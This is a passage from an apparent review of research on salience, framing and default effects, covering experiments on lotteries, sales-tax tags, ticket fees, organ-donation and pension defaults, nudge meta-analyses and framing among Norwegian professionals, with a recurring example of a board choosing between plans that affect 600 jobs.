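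Bordalo and colleagues reply that people first notice when one option merely rearranges another's payoffs or is plainly worse, and discard it before comparing payoffs. This is plausible for a table this simple, but it adds an informal editing step like Kahneman and Tversky's. Bordalo and colleagues had said that an advantage of their model was that it didn't need such a step for payoffs that two lotteries share.

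Prospect theory also has odd implications. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster cite work showing that the theory gives so much weight to tiny probabilities that a firm could in principle earn unlimited profit margins by selling ever more skewed lotteries with the same average payout. In their continuous version of salience theory, the price people will pay for such lotteries has an upper limit.

Choices between two lotteries also can't distinguish salience from regret. Other theorists have shown mathematically that, with only two options, the salience model is a special case of a general form of regret theory. The choices in Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's first experiment therefore fit either theory. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster think regret is an unlikely explanation on psychological grounds, because a student who took the safe amount never found out what the lottery would have paid.

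### Sales tax on shelf tags

Most people who cite evidence for salience mean studies of shopping rather than lotteries. In most American shops, the price on the shelf excludes sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take this tax into account.

The researchers worked with a supermarket in northern California, where the sales tax was 7.375%. For three weeks in 2006, they added tags showing the price with tax to about 750 products, including cosmetics and deodorants. The original price stayed on display, and shoppers paid the same amount as before. The researchers compared sales of the tagged products with sales of other toiletries in the same shop and with sales in two nearby shops.

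The tags reduced sales by about 8%. Chetty and colleagues compared this with the effect of an ordinary price rise. They estimated that a 1% price rise cuts sales of these products by about 1.6%, so a price rise as large as the tax would cut them by about 12%. The 8% fall is roughly two-thirds of that, so without the tags shoppers had been reacting to the tax only about a third as strongly as they would to an equal rise in the shelf price.

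In a survey, most shoppers correctly identified which products were subject to the tax. They knew about it but apparently didn't think about it while choosing.

The main weakness is that the researchers put the tags in only one shop and did not choose the products at random. Something else could have reduced toiletry sales there in those three weeks. The new tags may also have put shoppers off by looking unusual. But Chetty and colleagues found a similar pattern in decades of state records on alcohol. Drinkers cut back more when a state raised a tax included in the displayed price than when it raised one added at the till.

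### Ticket fees shown early or late

*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary, Sweeney and Tadelis, 2021) reports a much larger experiment on StubHub, a website where people resell tickets to concerts and sports events. StubHub adds its own fees to the seller's price.

In 2015, StubHub randomly divided several million users into two groups. One group saw prices with fees included from the start, and the other saw the fees only at checkout. Both groups could see the total before paying.

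Users who saw the fees late spent about 21% more in total and were about 14% more likely to buy a ticket, which implies that the average purchase was also about 6% larger. Some of them chose better, more expensive seats, so showing fees late did more than make people overlook a fee on a ticket they would have bought anyway. The effect also appeared among experienced users, who had had the chance to learn that fees were coming.

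This experiment used random assignment and a large sample, so it is stronger evidence than the supermarket study that it matters when buyers see the true price. Attention may not be the whole explanation, however. By the time users reached checkout, they had already spent time choosing a seat, and starting again would have taken more. Showing the fees late also made it harder to compare tickets. A website that delays its fees therefore makes a cheaper option harder to find, as well as making the full price less prominent.

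Something similar could happen with the board paper. If the redundancy costs of plan A appear only in the final section, directors may settle on the plan before they read about them, and the meeting would be too short to reopen the discussion.

### Why the field experiments do not test the formula

Chetty and colleagues and the StubHub team used "salience" to mean roughly how visible a price is. Their experiments show that visibility matters but don't test the salience function, which specifies how attention depends on the contrast between two amounts. In their review, Bordalo and colleagues classify hidden taxes under prominence. On this account, buyers consider a hidden cost only if they happen to recall it. The one-third figure from the supermarket is consistent with shoppers recalling the tax about a third of the time. It is equally consistent with every shopper always giving the tax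 a third of its proper weight, or with a third of shoppers adding it correctly and the rest ignoring it.

To test the function, a researcher would have to keep the display the same and vary how far a price is from the alternatives or from the prices buyers remember. Some experiments on past experience come closer to this. Lian and colleagues (2019), as described in the review, found that investors were more likely to choose a risky asset over a safe one with a low return if they had recently been used to higher returns. According to salience theory, today's returns look surprisingly low to these investors, so they concentrate on returns and neglect risk.

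In another experiment, Soltani and colleagues (2012) showed people a risky lottery, a safe lottery and a third, which they then withdrew. If the withdrawn lottery had the same chance of winning as the risky one but a bigger prize, people became more likely to choose the safe lottery. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that the memory of the bigger prize made the risky lottery's prize less striking. Soltani and colleagues' explanation, which predicts the same choice, is that people judge each amount relative to the range of amounts they have just seen.

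## Experiments on defaults and why they work

A default takes effect even when nobody compares the options, so someone who ends up with it may have preferred it, taken it as advice or not bothered to change it. It is hard to tell from the choice alone which of these happened.

### The organ donation experiment

In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published the best-known experiment on defaults. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new American state and had to confirm or change their status as organ donors. The default was non-donor for one group and donor for another, while a third group had no default and had to choose. Changing the default took one click.

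In *Defaults versus framing* (2023), Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,446 American online workers and preregistered their analysis. The table shows the share who agreed to donate.

| Default | 2003 experiment | 2023 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Not a donor | 42% | 62.5% |
| Donor | 82% | 73.5% |
| None (active choice) | 79% | 69.7% |

People in the third group had no default and had to decide for themselves. In 2003, almost as many of them agreed to donate as in the group with the donor default. Nearly all of the 40-point gap therefore came from the non-donor default, which lowered consent.

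This does not mean that one default was psychologically stronger than the other. A default can only change the outcome for people who would otherwise have picked the other option, and few people would have refused to donate. Suppose that a share s of people accept any default and the rest choose as they would without one. If p is the share who agree to donate in an active choice, then:

- with the donor default, p + s(1 − p) agree
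- with the non-donor default, p(1 − s) agree

The difference between the two is always s. In the replication it was 11 points, and with p at 69.7% the formulas give 73% and 62%, almost exactly the observed rates. For 2003 they give 87% and 47%, each about 5 points too high, which could easily be chance in groups of about 54 people. Both sets of results fit the idea that the same proportion of people accept the default, whichever one they are given.

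In the 600-jobs example, a drafter would therefore gain little by pre-ticking a plan that most directors already favour. If 80% of them would choose plan A with no default and 11% accept any default, pre-ticking plan A raises its support to 82%, while pre-ticking plan B lowers support for plan A to 71%.

According to *Putting public policy defaults to the test*, Thaler and Sunstein speculated that making people choose could register as many donors as presuming their consent. The third group's results in both experiments are consistent with this, at least for answers to an imaginary form.

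The replication confirms that the default matters but suggests a much smaller effect. The margin of error is about 6 points either way in the replication and about 17 in the original, so the ranges don't overlap. Small studies with striking results are more likely to become famous, which may explain part of the difference. Chandrashekar and colleagues also told some participants their decision would last only three years, which made no detectable difference to how many agreed.

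### Separating the default from the wording

Real opt-in and opt-out forms often differ in wording as well as in the default. An opt-in form asks people to tick a box if they want to be donors, and an opt-out form asks them to tick it if they don't. Chandrashekar and colleagues separated the effects of wording and default by repeating a 2002 experiment by Johnson, Bellman and Lohse.

In one experiment, researchers asked participants whether they wanted to hear about future health surveys. Half of them answered yes or no to "Notify me about more health surveys", and half to "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys". For each wording, the form preselected the answer that led to notification, the answer that prevented it, or no answer.

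The default made no overall difference. About 60.5% of people agreed to be notified when that was the default and 61.1% when it was not. But 91.7% agreed when the wording was positive and 28.9% when it was negative.

That gap is probably too large to reflect a change in what people wanted. If 28.9% agreed to be notified under the negative wording, about 71% must have answered "yes" to "Do NOT notify me". In a similar test about receiving information on organ donation, 25% answered "yes" to "Send me more information" and 35% to "Do NOT send me more information". So under both wordings, most people said yes about surveys and no about organ donation, as they would if many had overlooked the word "NOT".

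The default may also have had no effect because these participants earned money by answering surveys, so most of them probably knew that they wanted more surveys. The organ donation version doesn't settle whether defaults work in this kind of question, because Chandrashekar and colleagues report a default effect in their results but say in the abstract that they found none.

### Effort, endorsement and endowment

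Johnson and Goldstein suggested three reasons why people stay with a default. Changing it takes effort. People may also read it as a recommendation. The third reason is endowment, meaning the default becomes the reference point, so giving it up feels like a loss.

Effort includes physical steps, such as filling in a form, and the mental work of deciding. The organ donation experiments show that a default can matter even when the physical effort is a single click. In a randomised trial of electricity tariffs, *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* also found a strong effect, even though households could opt out by phone or online.

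The effort of deciding may matter more. In *Defaults and Attention*, Caplin and Martin gave people complex choices and measured their attention by the time they spent. Making a good option the default encouraged some people to "drop out" and accept it without looking at the alternatives. That can be a sensible way to save effort, but people may accept a poor option if the default is worse than they assume.

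*The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, a study of drug insurance for older Americans, found something similar outside the laboratory. Few people made an active choice, and whether they did was largely random, with about two-thirds of the variation coming from passing changes in the same person's attention. Someone who keeps a default one year and rejects it the next may therefore have been less busy the second year, rather than have changed their mind about the insurance.

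McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein's experiments on organ donation and pensions provide some of the evidence that people read defaults as recommendations. If this explanation is right, a default should lose influence when people distrust whoever set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers that found this. An explanation based on effort alone would not predict it, because a default is just as easy to accept when people distrust its source.

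Endowment is harder to isolate. In *Partitioning default effects* (2011), Dinner, Johnson, Goldstein and Liu tried to do so with three experiments, including one on choosing light bulbs. They found that a default changes the questions people ask themselves about the options, which in turn changes what they prefer. Query theory proposes the same process for framing, except that with a default, the pre-ticked box rather than the wording determines which question people ask first.

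### Calling an option the status quo

Experiments on the status quo make keeping the current option take as much effort as changing it. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser published the first of these in 1988. They described one option as the current arrangement and the others as changes to it, and participants had to pick an answer even if they wanted to keep things as they were.

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's scenarios in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans. In one scenario, a safety commission had to divide its budget between cars and roads. In the neutral version, participants chose between four splits, such as 70% for cars and 30% for roads. In another version, the commission already used the 70–30 split and could keep it or move 10%, 20% or 40% of the budget from cars to roads.

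In both experiments, every split was more popular as the status quo than as a change from it, with odds of being chosen at least 2.5 times as high. At 2.5 times the odds, an option that a quarter of people would choose as a change would attract about 45% as the status quo. The bias also appeared in a choice between college jobs and, less strongly, in a choice of investments.

The status quo effect was weak or absent in the fourth scenario, where participants chose the colour of a car. Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons: most people already know which colours they like, changing the colour had no obvious cost or risk, and the "status quo" was only the colour a dealer had offered two days earlier. The experiments can't show which of these mattered. But the first reason fits Johnson and Goldstein's (2004) argument in *Defaults and Donation Decisions* that people often have no ready-made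 preference about organ donation and form one in response to the question, which gives the form of the question more influence.

These results are good evidence that a default can work without saving any effort, but they don't fully isolate endowment. Participants could reasonably assume that the safety commission had a reason for its current budget, which would be a form of endorsement. The wording also changes with the status quo, from "60% for cars" to "decrease the car programme by 10%". And participants were reading about someone else's earlier decision, or one they had only imagined making. Real past choices could produce a stronger bias, for instance if people want to justify them.

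The budget scenario is the closest of the four to the board paper. If the drafter describes plan A as continuing the organisation's existing policy and plan B as departing from it, directors may lean towards plan A even if neither plan is ticked in advance on the form.

### How much the effect varies

Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average effect of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83) across 58 comparisons with 73,675 participants. By the same formula, the effect was about 0.86 in the 2003 organ donation experiment and about 0.24 in the 2023 replication.

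Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant reversal. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated that 98% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The figure was still 93% after they excluded studies with more than 1,000 people, whose precise results make any difference look real.

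They found little sign that journals had suppressed weak results. Trim-and-fill added eight hypothetical studies with large effects, which raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. They suggest that such studies may be missing because researchers don't bother to publish yet another demonstration of a strong effect. But trim-and-fill is unreliable when results vary this much, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the true average is above 0.68.

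Default effects were 0.7 to 0.9 higher in decisions about buying products or services and 0.5 to 0.6 lower in environmental decisions, although the environmental difference was not significant in some analyses. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold environmental preferences more firmly than preferences about products. They detected no difference between field and laboratory studies, or between choices with and without real money at stake.

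Two trained coders also rated how far each study's design involved endorsement, ease and endowment. Each extra point on the endorsement scale, which ran from 0 to 2, went with an effect 0.32 higher. Studies where endowment played a role had effects 0.31 higher than those where it didn't. Ease made no detectable difference, but this does not show that effort is unimportant, because few of the experiments varied how hard it was to opt out. Real institutions do vary this. Chile, for example, went from asking people to tick a box to requiring a notarised statement from anyone who did not want to donate organs.

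These ratings are rough because the coders judged the designs without asking participants what they had thought, and agreed only moderately about endorsement and ease. Even with all these features in the model, real differences between studies accounted for 92% of the remaining variation.

The confidence interval is for the average effect, so it is a poor guide to what a particular default will do. Its width implies that the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.58. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95% of new settings would have an effect between about −0.5 and 1.8. For an evenly split group, that range runs from a 25-point shift away from the default to a shift of nearly 80 points towards it, and about one default in eight would backfire. The calculation is rough, since real effects may not follow a bell curve, but it shows why an organisation should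 test a default before relying on the average.

People who set defaults are also poor judges of how much defaults influence choices. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes a game in which one player tried to get another to choose a particular option and could decide which option was the default. Players often failed to use this advantage, apparently because they did not realise how much it could help.

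### Why some defaults fail or backfire

White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, list several cases in which defaults failed. In one study, 52% of parents agreed to have their sons vaccinated against HPV when vaccination was the default, and 75% agreed when it was not. In another study, shoppers who were sceptical of the default settings for products such as computers tended to reject them.

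Distrust can explain the shoppers' response, as Krijnen's account of defaults would predict. It may also explain the parents' response, though they could instead have had strong views about vaccination. Jachimowicz and colleagues expect defaults to matter less when people have strong preferences or when they differ widely in what they want. They distinguish having a strong preference from facing an important decision. A director who knows that a decision is important but has no firm view may make the effort to compare the plans, yet still take the tick as advice.

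White and colleagues think whether a default works depends largely on how long the decision takes. They sorted ten earlier studies by how long the decision was likely to take. All three quick decisions showed a default effect, compared with only two of the seven slow ones. But the sorting was a matter of judgement. They classed organ donation as a quick decision in a study that found an effect and as a slow one in a study that didn't.

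White and colleagues' own experiments are a better test. Participants received an extra $0.10 and chose whether to give it to charity, though in some experiments the donation was imaginary. The researchers varied the default and gave people either two seconds or as long as they liked to decide. The table shows the share who donated in these experiments and several pilot studies, pooled for a total of 2,359 people.

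| Time to decide | Donating is the default | Not donating is the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
| Longer or unlimited | 61% | 51% | 10 points |

Much of the 45-point difference may be mechanical, because the page moved on by itself after two seconds and anyone who had not clicked would presumably have ended up with the default. In one experiment the average response time under the limit was exactly two seconds, with very little variation, which suggests that many people ran out of time. They may have had a clear preference but been unable to click on it in time.

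This would also explain a result that surprised White and colleagues. In their largest experiment, the default's effect under the time limit was 46 points among people who knew about the limit and 65 points among those who did not. White and colleagues suggest that the people who knew noticed the pressure and tried to correct for it. A simpler possibility is that people who didn't know about the limit saw no need to hurry, so more of them ran out of time.

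One experiment had no time limit and recorded how long people took to decide. The default increased donations among those who decided in under 1.6 seconds and reduced them among those who took more than 3.9 seconds. But rejecting the default required an extra click, so people who accepted it would have finished sooner whatever their reasons.

The 10-point effect without time pressure is easier to interpret, and it is close to the 11 points in the organ donation replication. In two earlier studies of longer decisions, people took about 20 seconds to a minute to choose light bulbs and around five minutes to choose hotel amenities. Time made no detectable difference to the default's effect in either study, although the groups' decision times in the hotel study differed by only about half a minute.

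Directors reading a paper usually have minutes or days, so the two-second experiments are weak evidence of how they would weigh a plan that the drafter had ticked. Those experiments are more like a meeting that ends before the board reaches the item. Plan A then goes ahead because nobody changed the tick, even if most directors would have voted for plan B.

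## Defaults in payrolls, donor registries and government trials

Experiments on defaults usually end when the participant makes a choice, but researchers have used payroll and hospital records to follow what happens afterwards in real institutions. An employee who joins a pension plan by default may later change the contribution, leave the company or withdraw the money, and someone who counts as an organ donor may never donate an organ. The researchers find that a default can have a large effect on people's first choice, a smaller effect on their behavior over the next few years, and sometimes no detectable effect on the final outcome.

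### Joining a pension plan

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that changed the default in its 401(k) plan, the standard US workplace retirement account. Employees had previously had to sign up, but the company began enrolling new employees automatically, with a contribution of 3% of pay, unless they opted out. About 86% of employees hired under automatic enrolment took part, compared with about half of those hired in the year before.

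The default also affected how much people saved. About three-quarters of the participants hired under automatic enrolment contributed exactly the default 3%. Many left their money in the default fund, although few employees had picked that rate and fund together when they had to choose for themselves. Some would probably have picked a higher rate if they'd had to fill in a form, so automatic enrolment may have reduced their saving while bringing in people who wouldn't otherwise have saved. Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

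The gap in participation narrows with time because people who have to sign up often do so eventually. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, an overview from the National Bureau of Economic Research, charts participation among employees hired before their company introduced automatic enrolment. About 25% were in the plan after one month, 55% after two months and 80% after 20 months. For many employees, automatic enrolment mainly affects when they join.

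An employer can also get people to join a savings plan sooner by requiring them to choose whether to join. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a company that required new employees to state their choice until it replaced paper forms with enrolment by telephone. Three months after starting work, 69% of the employees who had to choose were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who had to sign up themselves. Employees under the sign-up system took 30 months to reach the same pattern of saving.

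The 69% is lower than Madrian and Shea's 86%, but the figures come from different companies, so the difference may have little to do with the enrollment procedure. Active choice also has employees set their own contribution rate, which avoids the clustering at 3%.

### How much of the extra saving lasts

Many employers have added a second default, called auto-escalation, which raises employees' contributions every year unless they opt out. An American law now requires most new 401(k) plans to have automatic enrolment and auto-escalation. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) asked how much these defaults add to people's retirement savings once those people change jobs. They studied nine firms that introduced one or both defaults between 2005 and 2011, and compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

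They converted each employee's record into a single savings rate. They began with the employee's monthly contributions and added whatever employer contributions the person was entitled to keep on leaving. They assumed a steady return of 5% a year, so that luck in the stock market would not affect the comparison, and subtracted an estimate of the money people withdraw as cash. Finally, they calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same balance with no employer money and no withdrawals:

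c = b × 12 × (1.05^(1/12) − 1) / (1.05^(T/12) − 1)

Here b is the final balance as a share of annual salary and T is the number of months in the job. Suppose an employee contributes 6% of pay for two years, with no employer contributions, and builds up about 12.6% of a year's salary. If she cashes out half of it on leaving, b is 0.063 and c is 3%. If she cashes out all of it, c is zero, even though she contributed every month.

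The table shows how much each policy raised this rate, in percentage points of income, before adjusting for differences between the earlier and later employees.

| Default introduced | If first-year behaviour had continued | Using actual choices and the employer money people kept | After withdrawals as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment (4 firms) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Auto-escalation, where enrolment was already automatic (2 firms) | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
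| Both at once (3 firms) | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The first column is the sort of estimate earlier research would suggest. It assumes that 85% of employees accept auto-escalation, everyone keeps all of the employer's contributions, and nobody withdraws money early.

After adjusting for age, sex, salary and time in the job, Choi and colleagues put the final effects at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8 points. The auto-escalation estimate changes most because one of the two firms had hired better-paid people after the policy began. The average across all nine firms was 0.6 points, compared with 2.6 under the optimistic assumptions. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, the increase is still about a fifth of what employees saved without the policy.

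Automatic enrolment can raise participation sharply but saving only modestly. At one firm, it raised the share of employees contributing in their fourth month, when they first became eligible, by 72 percentage points. But the default contribution rate was only 2%, so average contributions, including the employer's, rose by 1.6% of pay. About a fifth of new employees had left the firm by their fourth month.

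Another firm had the highest default of the four that introduced only automatic enrolment, at 5%, but the smallest effect. Its employees already tended to save a lot. The two groups' contributions differed by 2.3% of pay at the opt-out deadline and by only 0.6% at the end of the first year.

Employees were also less passive than the first few months suggest. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month. People without automatic enrolment raised their rates faster than people with it and gradually caught up.

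Earlier studies had found that about 85% of employees accepted auto-escalation, but researchers had mostly checked whether employees opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues looked at actual contributions in 21 plans and found that they rose for 43% of employees on the first escalation date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Even among employees who accepted the increases, most would have raised their contributions at a similar pace anyway.

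Acceptance of auto-escalation may be higher elsewhere. In plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, it was 60% to 63%. When Choi and colleagues substituted these rates for their own, their estimated effect rose to 0.9 points for auto-escalation alone and 1.1 for both defaults together. They consider this optimistic because it assumes none of the additional people would have raised their contributions without the default.

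The largest losses at most firms came when people changed jobs. Departing employees cashed out 42% of their balances on average. Employers could close accounts below $1,000 without asking, and nearly all of that money left the pension system. But people also withdrew about 35% of balances between $10,000 and $20,000, which employers could not close. Employees hired under the new defaults were more likely to leave with small balances, and they cashed out a share about 9 percentage points higher.

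Withdrawals also reduced the number of people who had any savings. At the firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, the share of employees who had no savings fell by 25 percentage points before counting withdrawals, but by only 12 points after.

Nine firms are too few for a precise national figure, and the result depends on the assumption that people who leave will behave the same way at their next employer, under the same kind of plan. But the problems identified in the study are common. A pension administrator with more than two million participants reports that 40% of departing workers cash out their whole balance.

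It is harder to say whether the default has failed when someone cashes out, because a person who has just lost a job may need the money for rent. Choi and colleagues do not try to calculate whether employees were better off. They cite a much larger study in which people took on extra unsecured debt equal to about 20% of the pension saving that automatic enrolment created, but were less likely to get into financial distress.

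Much of the loss is also specific to American rules, since many other countries do not let people withdraw their pensions early. In Britain, the share of employees opting out did not rise significantly when the minimum default contribution went up from 2% to 5% and then 8% of income. One reason is that opting out also meant giving up a larger contribution from the employer.

### Registered donors and actual donations

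The gap between a default's effect on paperwork and its effect on outcomes may be even wider for organ donation. The 2003 article that reported the online donation experiment also compared consent rates across Europe. About 12% of people counted as consenting in Germany, which used opt-in, and over 99% in neighbouring Austria, which used opt-out.

An Austrian who had never thought about organ donation counted as consenting, so these figures do not measure the same behaviour. The contrast shows how few people change their status, but it can't show how many Austrians wanted to be donors.

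It also can't show how many transplants took place. Few people die in circumstances that allow donation. Hospital staff must then recognise a possible donor, keep the organs usable and arrange a transplant quickly. In many countries, they also ask the family, even where the law presumes consent. Changing the default doesn't add intensive-care beds or transplant coordinators. It may make the family's decision harder, since silence under opt-out is weaker evidence of what the person wanted than a signed card under opt-in.

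The best way to measure the effect of an opt-out law is to follow the same countries before and after they adopt it. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) did this in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, using records of deceased donors from Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. On average, donations did not increase after the switch. They also did not begin to rise faster, as they might have if hospitals and families needed time to adapt.

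This is better evidence than a comparison between Germany and Austria, because permanent differences between countries in their hospitals, religion or causes of death can't affect the result. But five countries are a small sample, and other things changed in each over the same years. A modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, especially as donations fell during the Covid-19 pandemic. Dallacker and colleagues conclude that a new default is unlikely to increase donations unless governments also invest in health care, inform the public and address relatives' concerns.

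The board in the 600-jobs example could be in a similar position. A pre-ticked box might get plan A approved, but the 200 jobs would be saved only if managers carried out the plan.

### The dispute over nudges as a whole

Defaults are one type of nudge. A nudge changes the choice architecture to influence what people do, without removing options or significantly changing their financial incentives. Other nudges include reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with neighbours.

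Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect size of d = 0.43. They also found signs of publication bias, which they judged moderate. Two replies in the same journal argued that this bias largely explained the result.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data by combining many statistical models, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. Some of the models estimate how strongly the literature favours significant results. Others check whether imprecise studies report larger effects, and use this pattern to estimate what a very precise study would find. The second reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), applied three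 other corrections.

More recently, the Replication Index blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) defended many of the original findings, using a method limited to results in the intended direction.

| Analysis | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.43 |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming moderate bias | 0.31 |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming severe bias | 0.08 |
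| Maier and colleagues, all effects | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise effect from each study | 0.11 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, three corrections | −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 |
| Replication Index, positive results only | 0.37 |

Maier and colleagues chose a title that is stronger than their results. When they included all the effects, the data were about equally likely whether or not nudges had an average effect, so they didn't settle the question. When they included only the most precise effect from each study, the data were about three times as likely if there was an average effect as if there was none, which Maier and colleagues describe as weak evidence that nudges work on average.

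An average near zero could also hide nudges that work well. Replication Index points out that 91% of the published effects are positive. The corrections assume that true effects follow a bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, many studies with negative effects must have gone unpublished. But perhaps few nudges backfire, most do very little and some work well. The published results would look much the same either way, so they can't show which explanation is right.

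This criticism is fair, but 0.37 is the answer to a different question. If true effects have an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the model used by Maier and colleagues, only about 55% of nudges work in the intended direction, and the average effect among those is about 0.26. An official who can't tell in advance which nudges will work should expect an effect of 0.04, and the average among the successes is of little use to them.

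Even the individual effects can be misleading. The largest that Replication Index examines is d = 3.08, from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions and customers ate more. Everyone who finished the main dish had the same score, so there was little variation between people, which made d very large. The effect was about 0.8 when measured by the calories in the whole meal. The research blog Data Colada used the same meta-analysis as a typical example when it criticized meta-analysis in general.

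For defaults, the results for each type of nudge matter more than the overall average. The corrected effect was about zero for nudges that provide information and 0.01 for nudges that help people act on their intentions, such as reminders. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, it was 0.12, or 0.23 with only the most precise effects. The uncertainty was large, and the first estimate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.43. These nudges include defaults, but also changes in effort and in the range of options, so the effect for defaults alone could be higher or lower.

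Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their pessimism, citing the 2019 default meta-analysis. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) also found a large average effect for defaults, d = 0.58. But the estimate was based on only 14 effects, and the confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 1.00.

### Complete records from government nudge units

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the need for such corrections by obtaining records of every trial, successful or not, from two American nudge units, teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. One unit worked with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities.

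DellaVigna and Linos analysed 126 randomised trials from these records, covering 23 million people, and compared them with 26 trials from academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the researchers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials. Under the bell-curve method, a rise of 8.7 points from the journal trials' starting level of 26% converts to a d of roughly 0.25, and a rise of 1.4 points from the government trials' starting level of 17% converts to roughly 0.05. The second figure happens to be very close to the corrected average that Maier and colleagues found with a different set of studies.

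The size of the trials explains much of the difference. A nudge was typically given to 484 people in the journal trials and about 10,000 in the government ones. A typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, while a typical government trial could detect effects as small as 0.8 points. If a nudge really adds 1.4 points, a small trial will usually reach statistical significance only when chance makes the nudge look much better than it is, so publication bias favours overestimates.

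The journal trials showed signs of selective publication. In nine, the strongest result was just above the usual threshold for significance, while it was just below in only two. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) estimated that correcting for this selection would reduce the journals' 8.7 points to 3.2, although with a wide margin of error. The final version attributes about 70% of the gap between the journals and the government to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges. For example, academic researchers more often dealt with people face to face, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

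A government department planning another reminder letter should therefore expect an effect closer to 1.4 points than 8.7. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the government results, and most were too optimistic, with a typical guess of 4 points. People who worked on nudges for a living guessed about 2.

But neither average includes changes of default, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded them to make the two sets of trials more comparable. Only two journal trials and one government trial had tested such a change, the latter in two of its treatment groups. Including these changes makes both averages slightly larger.

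This is partly because they applied the definition of a default strictly. A flu jab appointment that a clinic books for someone does not qualify, since a person who ignores it remains unvaccinated. But the main reason is that institutional constraints largely prevent the nudge units from changing defaults. DellaVigna and Linos therefore suggest that 1.4 points probably understates what behavioural research can achieve.

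The pension studies come closest to providing similar records for defaults, because a payroll includes the employees the default didn't affect. But the firms studied may over-represent defaults that worked. Choi and colleagues found some of the policies by looking for sudden jumps in the number of employees at one contribution rate, so, as they acknowledge, they may have missed defaults with weaker effects.

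## Framing and defaults among professionals and in organisations

Most participants in framing experiments have been students or online workers answering for themselves. The directors in the 600-jobs example have professional experience, are responsible for other people's jobs, and decide as a group. Any of these differences might make them less sensitive to how a paper presents its options. Researchers have tested the effect of experience fairly often and the effect of responsibility for others less often, but they have hardly studied boards.

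### Norwegian advisers and managers

Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four preregistered experiments with 1,337 people in Norway. Each participant chose between a safe and a risky option in a problem modelled on the disease problem. Financial advisers at a trade union read about a pension investment. Leaders at a municipality and a hospital read about layoffs, a topical subject during the Covid-19 pandemic. A general sample of employees and leaders, recruited mainly through LinkedIn, read about a salary negotiation.

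About half the participants decided for themselves and the rest for a client or colleague. Everyone saw both the gain and loss wording, in random order, and rated their preference each time from 1 (strongly prefer the safe option) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one). All the choices were hypothetical.

| Participants and problem | Number | Average, gain wording | Average, loss wording | Partial η² |
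|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers, pension | 271 | 3.16 | 3.48 | 0.019 |
| Municipal leaders, layoffs | 237 | 4.30 | 4.70 | 0.033 |
| Hospital leaders, layoffs | 239 | 4.11 | 4.44 | 0.040 |
| General sample, salary | 590 | 3.28 | 3.61 | 0.041 |

All four groups leaned further towards the risky option under the loss wording, and each difference was statistically significant. After differences in people's general taste for risk are removed, the wording accounts for 2% to 4% of the remaining variation (last column). Dividing each shift by the spread of answers gives a Cohen's d of 0.15 to 0.18, compared with 0.60 for the disease problem in Many Labs 1. The averages stayed below 5, the point of no preference, so the loss wording weakened the typical preference for safety but did not reverse it.

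The smaller effect may have nothing to do with expertise. Participants saw both versions, so they could keep their answers consistent, and no lay group answered the pension or layoff problems for comparison. Answers in the general sample, whose problem was not tailored to their work, shifted about as much as the leaders' answers did.

Mayiwar also reports Bayes factors, which slightly favour no effect of wording in three of the experiments. But these values match a calculation that treats each person's two answers as coming from different people. Pairing the answers gives factors in favour of an effect of roughly 1, 4 and 8 for the first three groups and several thousand for the general sample. So the evidence is inconclusive for the financial advisers and very strong for the general sample.

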